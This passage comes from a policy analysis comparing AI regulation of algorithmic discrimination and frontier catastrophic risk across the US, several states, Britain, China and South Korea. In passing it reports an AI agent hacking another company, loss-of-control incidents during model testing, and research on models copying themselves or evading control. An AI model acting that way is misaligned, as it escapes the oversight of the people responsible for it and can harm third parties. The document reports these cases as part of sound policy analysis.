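The Great American AI Act is the broadest of these. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the 269-page draft. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that it would write existing federal AI programmes into law.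 That would protect them from the kind of sudden reversal that ended Biden's reporting rules.

The freeze's effect on discrimination would depend on where courts drew the line between developing AI and using it. A state law requiring vendors to test their models for bias could count as a rule on development and be blocked, while a law requiring employers to tell applicants about a screening tool would more likely count as a rule on use and survive. The freeze could also stop state safety laws, since those apply mainly to developers. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Advocates on both issues criticized the bill, although it offered more new federal protection against catastrophic risk than the White House had.

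The Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would go further by requiring developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The AI Civil Rights Act has only Democratic sponsors, led by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke. It would require developers and users of algorithms to check them for discrimination before and after putting them to use. No federal law now generally requires such checks.

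Bipartisan support has not been enough to pass a safety bill. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), and three senators were still negotiating the safety bill that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members more willing to regulate AI development but did not expect a law to pass quickly. Trump's opposition to regulation was one obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In the Senate's last week before the November elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

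The alarm of 2026 had by then produced an executive order and many proposals, but no statute on either harm. This is consistent with Kingdon's theory, in which a policy window can close before anyone assembles a majority. If officials had acted only on the strength of the evidence, the long record of discrimination should have helped the civil rights bill at least as much as Mythos helped the safety bills. Party politics better explains why the civil rights bill had no Republican sponsor.

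### Money for testing and for civil rights

Federal spending on civil rights enforcement is much larger than the known budget for testing frontier models. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave the EEOC $455 million and set aside up to $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute, a ratio of about 45 to 1. The EEOC's money covers every kind of job discrimination, however, so the ratio doesn't compare spending on the two AI harms. The agency received about 88,500 new charges that year, and its published totals don't show how many involved an algorithm. If each charge cost the same to handle, about 1,950 algorithm-related charges, or 2.2% of the total, would have cost as much as the institute's $10 million.

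Both figures also leave out other agencies. The Justice Department and the housing department enforce civil rights laws too, and the Department of Energy has tested models for nuclear risks. Since June 2026 the NSA has had a central role in assessing models, but it doesn't publish its budget. The June order provided no new money, so agencies have to carry it out with what Congress has already given them. The order gave the budget office 30 days to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws.

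The White House asked Congress to cut the EEOC's budget for fiscal year 2026 by roughly 4%, to about $435 million. That cut would have weakened enforcement against biased software much less than the instruction to close disparate-impact charges did.

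## Colorado's discrimination law and the frontier safety laws of California and New York

Congress has passed no statute on either harm, but several states have. Colorado enacted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original was due to take effect. California and New York enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models in 2025, and neither state has repealed its law. This contrast may not mean that discrimination laws are harder to keep than safety laws, because California's governor vetoed a much stronger safety bill in 2024 and the remaining laws in all three states mostly require companies to disclose information.

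### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether to offer them a job, loan or home. Developers of these systems, and the "deployers" that used them, would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A company doesn't breach it just because a biased decision occurred, but may breach it by ignoring a risk that a sensible company would have dealt with.

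A deployer that took certain steps would have gained a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), these steps included running a risk management programme, completing an impact assessment of each system and reviewing each system every year for discrimination. The deployer also had to notify people, let them correct wrong data and appeal to a human where feasible, and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions.

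Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado's consumer protection statute counts each affected consumer as a separate violation, so an employer that broke the law with 50 applicants could have owed $1 million.

### How Colorado came to replace it

The legislature passed the bill four weeks after its introduction, by 28 votes to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with "reservations". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts what followed. Within weeks Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and other leading Democrats asked for a delay until January 2027. In a special session that August, legislators postponed the start from February to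 30 June 2026 but changed nothing else. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, called it "really problematic".

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change Grok's output, was too vague, and regulated conduct outside Colorado. It also objected that the definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". That exemption covered only systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants.

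The federal government joined the suit on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, and an official accused such laws of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". According to the National Law Review, the intervention was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Executive Order 14365. The department feared that companies would remove disparities by treating people differently by race, a concern it repeated in its later opinion on the EEOC guidelines. But a company can also reduce a disparity without doing this, by dropping a criterion that has nothing to do with the job.

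No court has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April, the magistrate judge put enforcement on hold at the request of all the parties. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

Colorado was already working to replace the law when xAI sued. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) mentions that Polis had released draft language in March, and the state's leaders had wanted changes since 2024. The lawsuit probably made legislators hurry. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of" his time.

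### What the new law keeps

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports of discrimination to the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained human with authority to overrule the system, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers documentation about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

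The law also confirms that existing state discrimination law applies to automated decisions. A court can hold both the developer and the deployer liable, in proportion to their fault, and a contract can't make one party pay for the other's discrimination. These liability rules may matter more to a software vendor than the notices do.

The main loss is that the new law doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Suppose a screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A rejected woman will learn that software influenced the decision, and if the tool missed her degree she can have that corrected, but she can't demand a correction of the score itself. She also won't learn the selection rates, which the employer doesn't have to calculate. The annual reviews in the 2024 law were meant to find such patterns, while individual explanations mostly reveal mistakes about one person.

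Enforcement will be light at first. The attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated, and individuals can't sue under the new law. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough to pay for two-fifths of a full-time position.

Business groups and consumer groups still disagree about the detailed rules. A draft from October 2026 would presume that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed its output and reached the same result, unless the deployer could rebut this. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter may agree with the software for independent reasons.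 That is true, but without some presumption a rejected applicant would struggle to show what the recruiter had relied on. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

The court order is a larger problem because it bars Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs before a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after one. xAI doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after the final rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), listed no such request by mid-November. Unless the court changes its order, companies will have to send people notices from January, but nobody will be able to penalise those that don't.

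### SB 1047 and the safety laws that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the safety bill behind the 2024 argument over evidence, three months after Polis signed Colorado's law. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The bill would also have required safety assessments, independent audits and a means of shutting a model down (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it sorted models by size rather than by how people used them.

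A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so each developer largely chooses its own limits. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

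New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025 only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to California's law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the final maximum fines as $1 million and $3 million.

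New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and created a permanent office to oversee developers. Developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports, so the public will see a company's promises more easily than its failures. The act counts loss of control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an AI agent that hacked another company without hurting anyone might not qualify. Newsom seems to have noticed a similar problem in California, and in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans. Mills expects these to extend reporting to "loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacking.

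New York is spending far more on its new law than Colorado is on its law. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office hired its first full-time employee in September. In November the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026), and Hochul launched an AI research centre backed by $55 million. The centre will help review developers' safety frameworks, but it is mainly for research, so comparing its budget with Colorado's $46,190 would exaggerate the difference in enforcement.

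| Bill | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and users of AI for consequential decisions | Reasonable care, risk programmes, impact assessments | $20,000 per violation | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | A somewhat narrower group | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | $20,000 per violation | Starts 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
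| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Reasonable care, audits, ability to shut down | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |

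### Discrimination laws in other states

Despite Colorado's retreat, several other states have or are considering laws against AI discrimination. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to ban employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants, even unintentionally. The ban took effect in January 2026, and employers must also tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. Bills pending in New Jersey would require bias audits of hiring tools, as New York City already does for some tools. According to Mills, Connecticut employers have been unable since October 2026 to use an automated system as a defense against a discrimination claim.

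California also regulates both harms. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes California privacy rules that, from January 2027, will let people opt out of some automated decisions unless the company offers an appeal to a human. These rules are California's closest equivalent to Colorado's new law, which is still broader even after the cuts. Colorado's law covers any system that materially influences a decision, whereas California's rules apply to systems that substantially replace human judgement.

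Other states have done less. Texas considered a bill like Colorado's but in 2025 passed a law that bans only AI developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under that law, disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove intent, so a vendor whose tool unintentionally rejects too many women is unlikely to be liable. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in March 2025. Amendments to older civil rights laws have done better than broad new duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which supports the idea that governments find it easiest to use existing law.

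### Which differences could explain the outcomes

Colorado's laws cover far more companies than SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They apply to employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, among others, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no estimate of what its new rules would cost businesses, so a comparison of cost per company has to use invented figures. For example, if 5,000 Colorado businesses with $5 million in revenue each paid $20,000 a year to comply, and eight developers with $500 million in revenue each paid $2 million, every company would spend 0.4% of its revenue. The Colorado businesses would spend $100 million in total, and the developers would spend $16 million.

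The larger number of opponents helps explain Colorado's trouble and counts against Wilson's expectation that a few companies with a lot at stake will have the advantage. SB 1047 fits Wilson better, because a few developers and investors fought it and won. The same kind of opponent was less stubborn about milder laws. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reportedly lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year but supported it a month after Hochul signed it, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

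**The type of duty** fits more of the cases. California's SB 1047 and Colorado's 2024 law both required reasonable care to prevent harm, and neither took effect. New York's legislators dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models to get their bill signed. In each state, a milder version that relied mostly on disclosure then became law. These comparisons within a state are more informative than comparisons between states because the governor and the type of harm stayed the same. They also fit Casper and colleagues' argument that process rules are easier to justify than limits when evidence is weak, except that in Colorado's case the evidence of discrimination was comparatively strong. Illinois is the main counterexample, since its ban on discriminatory effects has survived. But that ban largely restates employers' existing duties under civil rights law, and it doesn't require impact assessments.

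xAI's suit against Colorado is poor evidence that developers object to discrimination rules in particular, because the company has also sued over other kinds of AI laws. It has challenged a California law on the disclosure of training data, which the Knight First Amendment Institute is helping to defend. It has also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Legislators passed that ban by 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

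**Partisan meaning** explains the federal intervention well. The Justice Department attacked Colorado's law as an attempt to impose an ideology, and the FTC's proposal still singled it out after Colorado repealed it. A safety framework for frontier models is less obviously connected to the dispute over diversity programmes. Partisanship also fits the difference between Texas and Illinois. It doesn't explain why Colorado backed down, because Democrats controlled the state throughout and Polis voiced his doubts in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that Polis supported the Republican attempt to freeze state AI laws for ten years. Republicans co-sponsored the replacement law, but Democrats led the work on it.

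Timing could also explain much of the pattern. Colorado's law and SB 1047 were first attempts from 2024, when legislators had few earlier laws to copy. By late 2025, California's legislators had a report from the state's own expert panel, and New York's had California's text. Developers also had more reason to accept rules that resembled the safety frameworks they already published.

Comparing the three states doesn't reveal which of these differences mattered most, because Colorado differs from the other two in nearly all of them. It regulated more companies, required more of them and chose a subject that the federal government was attacking. California and New York aren't independent cases either, since one largely copied the other. Illinois and Connecticut may provide a better test, because each has passed rules on both AI in employment and frontier models. If legislators in either state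 weaken one set of rules and keep the other, that would rule out several explanations that remain possible for Colorado, because both sets would have faced the same state politics.

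## How Britain defined the work of its AI institute

When Britain's AI institute started in 2023, its remit covered both bias and catastrophic risk. The government removed bias from the remit in 2025. This change is easier to interpret than the contrast between Colorado and California because the institute and its chairman stayed the same.

### The Bletchley summit

The institute grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the European Union in agreeing to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They listed fairness and bias mitigation among many matters that needed attention, called all of them "critically important" and welcomed work in "existing fora". They addressed frontier models separately, warning that misuse or problems of control could cause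 "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They set an agenda only for frontier risks, consisting of shared research and national policies such as safety tests. In a press release, the UK government placed bias and privacy among the risks "beyond frontier AI".

At Bletchley, Marietje Schaake of Stanford drew the line differently in her summary of a roundtable she chaired on frontier AI's effects on society. The summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023), described existing frontier AI as a threat to civil rights, fairness and equality. If that is right, a body that tests frontier models is an obvious choice to test them for bias.

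### The first remit

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the "unlikely but extreme" possibility of humanity losing control of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Biased outputs and "systemic discrimination" came under effects on society. The institute's remit covered what government scientists would study and imposed no duties on anyone. The institute was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model.

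The institute did test for bias. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described repeating an earlier study of image generators with newer models. The pictures were better but the stereotypes remained, and a request for "a poor white person" sometimes still produced mostly non-white faces.

Its researchers also designed a new test of career advice. They invented teenagers with various interests and personalities, had a language model advise them as a friend might, and checked whether the advice depended on the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. It recommended becoming a historian 74% of the time if the parents were less affluent, compared with 4% if they were affluent.

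That is a very large gap, though the institute chose this example to illustrate its results. The example also shows that "bias" covers more than discrimination law does. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects people from unfair treatment based on sex, race, disability and several other traits, but not social class. A recruitment tool that favoured the children of affluent parents would break that law only if it also put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

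Bias soon got less attention. The institute's first results from tests of frontier models, published in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The institute still had a team working on effects on society, but since February that team had planned to concentrate on AI's psychological effects and its influence on what people believe. Some interest in bias remained. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute invited grant applications on topics that included biased AI in transport and emergency services.

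### The change of name

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had taken office the previous July, renamed the body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. It also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

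Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". The founding documents and the career-advice test show that this was an exaggeration. But the first published results on frontier models had contained nothing on bias, so the renaming ended a line of work that had already shrunk.

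Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the government's AI institute dropping its work on bias. He pointed out in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had promised to tackle such harms through its AI institute, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. He referred to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. In one British case, which had come to light two months earlier, an internal assessment at the Department for Work and Pensions found that software for flagging possible benefit fraud picked out people of some ages and nationalities more often than others.

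Birtwistle was concerned about the work that Britain's institute would stop doing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, feared instead that the British institute would do its security work badly. In a statement that did not mention bias, she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear frontier models for military use before they were ready.

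The government's reasons for the change are harder to establish. Meyer suggested that Britain was falling into line with President Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order less than four weeks before. Britain and the United States had also refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris that week. The timing supports Meyer's suggestion, but only as circumstantial evidence. Kyle explained the change by saying that the public expected such an institute to concentrate on serious security risks. Party control explains less here than it does in the United States, since a Conservative government put bias into the remit and a Labour government removed it.

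### Who else works on bias

Kyle did have an answer to Birtwistle. He wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was addressing bias through "initiatives like the Fairness Innovation Challenge" and through work on AI assurance, or methods for checking that AI systems are safe and trustworthy (Kyle, 2025). He gave no budget or staff numbers for either.

Through the Challenge, the government shared about £465,000 among four projects, on higher education, finance, health care and recruitment, which it had chosen in 2024, before the renaming. The AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year, about 140 times as much. It is fairer to compare grants with grants, and the institute is mobilising more than £15 million for outside research, over 30 times the Challenge's total. Counting the assurance work would narrow the difference by an unknown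 amount.

In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish Kyle's former department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute moved there too. Kyle had made the abolished department responsible for work on fairness, though that work may have continued after the move.

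Regulators that Kyle did not mention do much of Britain's work on AI bias, under laws older than the institute. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published the results of its audits of recruitment software in November 2024. It found tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with protected traits, and others that inferred a person's sex or ethnicity from their name, and it made almost 300 recommendations to the companies it audited. In June 2025, after the institute had dropped bias from its work, the ICO made automated decisions in recruitment and public services a priority of its AI strategy. That month Parliament relaxed the general restrictions on fully automated decisions, though people kept the right to contest such decisions.

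The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the equality regulator, supported a Black Uber Eats courier who had trouble with the company's facial recognition checks and won a settlement in 2024. In August 2025 the EHRC got permission to intervene in a court case about London police's use of live facial recognition, and drew attention to the high number of Black men the system flagged.

In the mid-2020s the EHRC had a budget of about £17 million a year and roughly 200 staff for all its work on equality and human rights. The ICO had about 1,000 staff, but it also dealt with nuisance calls, data breaches and freedom of information. These totals don't show how many people worked on AI bias. If 2% of the ICO's staff and 5% of the EHRC's did, that would be about 30 people, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the institute.

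Kyle was therefore right that other bodies already dealt with bias, and the two regulators have powers the institute lacks. The ICO can fine a company, and the EHRC can take one to court. But they mostly examine particular tools that organisations already use, while the institute gets access to leading models before their release. It could have checked whether a new model was more biased than its predecessor before thousands of companies built products on it. The regulators are poorly placed to do this, and the EU's Code of Practice leaves much the same gap.

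### Loss of control under the new name

The renamed institute still covered the risk of "AI running amok", though Meyer had taken the renaming to mean that it was giving up on that too. In his letter to the committee, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government could not ignore them. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a government answer in the House of Lords in October 2025, listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects.

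By 2026 the institute listed seven examples of its research areas. Three directly concern loss of control: alignment (whether AI systems behave as people intend), control (how to oversee systems that don't) and autonomy (whether they can copy themselves, do AI research or evade attempts to control them). Cyber misuse and safeguards mainly concern people who use AI to do harm. The other two are AI's influence on people's views and society's resilience as AI spreads. Bias is not on the list, although work on resilience might touch on it. "Security" therefore covers more in Britain than in the United States, where the government left loss of control out of its instructions to the renamed institute.

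The backgrounds of the institute's staff may explain this. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but other leaders had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If staff at a policy body tend to find the problems they already know, people from those companies would keep studying what models might do on their own, even under a security label.

The institute also kept growing. The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024, less than a quarter of its later number. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, about seven times the EHRC's annual budget. The promise followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, a response Kingdon's theory would predict. But most of the growth in staff came earlier and continued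 through a change of government. That supports the rival prediction that attention to catastrophic risk lasts once it has its own office.

### The Manchester Compact and the missing AI bill

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham, also from Labour, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, when Britain leads the group. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he hopes to have the compact signed at a summit that November.

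Burnham relied heavily on the AI Security Institute, which had written to him the day before he spoke to MPs. He told them the institute believed, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute was more cautious about timing, noting in its *Technical primer*, published the day Burnham spoke, that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

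The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

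None of these mentions bias or discrimination, which the Bletchley signatories had at least acknowledged. The third could cover both harms, since an independent expert can test a model for prejudice as well as hacking ability. But the institute's remit leaves out bias, and Burnham has asked it to draft new international standards for the G20 to discuss. A 2025 decision about one British institute could therefore influence what an international agreement covers in 2027, unless other governments add discrimination during the negotiations.

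Burnham also disclosed that hackers had used AI tools in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He ordered an investigation and a review of cyber defences across government, and promised to pass a bill on the security of essential services. The attack was a focusing event in the strict sense, but most of the domestic measures that followed concerned hacking.

Britain still has no law specifically on frontier models, although Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful ones. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether to review the voluntary approach, given that the institute's tests had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. The minister replied that existing law covered many of them and that conversations about further policy were continuing.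 A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first.

Labour's promise did not mention discrimination. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 and again in 2025 that would have required AI to comply with equality law and, as far as practicable, to avoid perpetuating unlawful discrimination found in its input data. It did not become law. For now, Britain has a larger dedicated budget for catastrophic risk than for discrimination, but stronger legal duties on discrimination. An employer that uses a biased tool can lose a case under the Equality Act, while developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily.

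## China, South Korea, India, African states and the international summits

The G20 members that Burnham hopes to win over include China, India, South Korea, South Africa and the African Union. Britain leaves discrimination to older equality law and gives catastrophic risk to a security institute, and none of these members divides the work in quite the same way. China deals with both harms largely through the regulator that controls online content. South Korea covers both in one law, and India has decided it needs no new AI law for now. African governments have written mostly about development.

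### China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies to use a customer's habits and preferences to set unreasonably different prices. A travel app might, for instance, quote a loyal customer 600 yuan for a room that it offers a new customer for 500. The rule protects consumers, but it isn't about discrimination in the American or European sense, because loyalty is not a protected trait. A 2021 draft would also have banned discriminatory user labels, but the final text left that out.

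China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to discrimination law. Companies must take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health when they choose training data and when they run a service. Few Western laws prohibit discrimination by occupation. But the rules apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a bank that assesses borrowers with an in-house model.

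The same article requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that might undermine state power or national unity. A 2024 technical document on compliance lists 31 risks, including nine kinds of discrimination and eight violations of those values. A chatbot that insults people from Henan province would fail the same review as one that calls for the Party's overthrow. Such a review can catch an offensive sentence but is less suited to finding that a tool rejects more women than men. The rules also do little about the state's own conduct. Huawei had earlier tested face recognition software with an alarm for Uyghurs, and the company said it was only a test.

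Loss of control became prominent later, in September 2025, when TC260, a standards committee that works with the internet regulator, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. The new version adds a governance principle on preventing loss of control. In China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, the researcher Wang Yingchun called the change a "major leap" and said that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

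The framework gives detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, but it is guidance, not law. China therefore has binding but loosely worded duties on discrimination, and mostly advice on loss of control. On paper, it still gave loss of control more weight in 2025 than the United States did, because CAISI's instructions omitted the subject.

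It is harder to tell what Chinese officials mean by control. The regulator's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, promises "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI. "Controllable" could mean that people can stop the system or that it never produces banned political content, and a company could achieve either without the other. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a regulator with years of experience in censorship to be better at enforcing the content ban.

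### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" uses, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes drinking water, nuclear plants, medical devices, school assessment and "employment and loan assessments", so a hiring tool is in the same category as software that helps run a reactor.

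Companies responsible for high-impact AI must explain its results and main criteria, provide for human oversight, plan how to protect users and keep records. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that they need only "make efforts" to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights beforehand. That assessment is the step most likely to uncover discrimination before it harms anyone.

The Act has separate duties for very large models, whose developers must identify, assess and reduce risks. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists three criteria for such models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The last criterion is surprising in a rule about frontier models because it concerns rights rather than weapons or loss of control. The Ministry of Science and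 ICT considered the American standard when it set the threshold in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but its developer would have none of these duties in South Korea. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world yet met the Korean standard, though the government expected some to meet it soon.

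*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains why South Korea followed the EU's model although it had no common market to harmonise. The science ministry wanted a law quickly and hoped to extend its authority to AI. It also had to satisfy activist groups and progressive legislators who wanted strict safeguards. The law's term "high-impact" came from a Canadian bill that died in January 2025, the month the Korean law was enacted.

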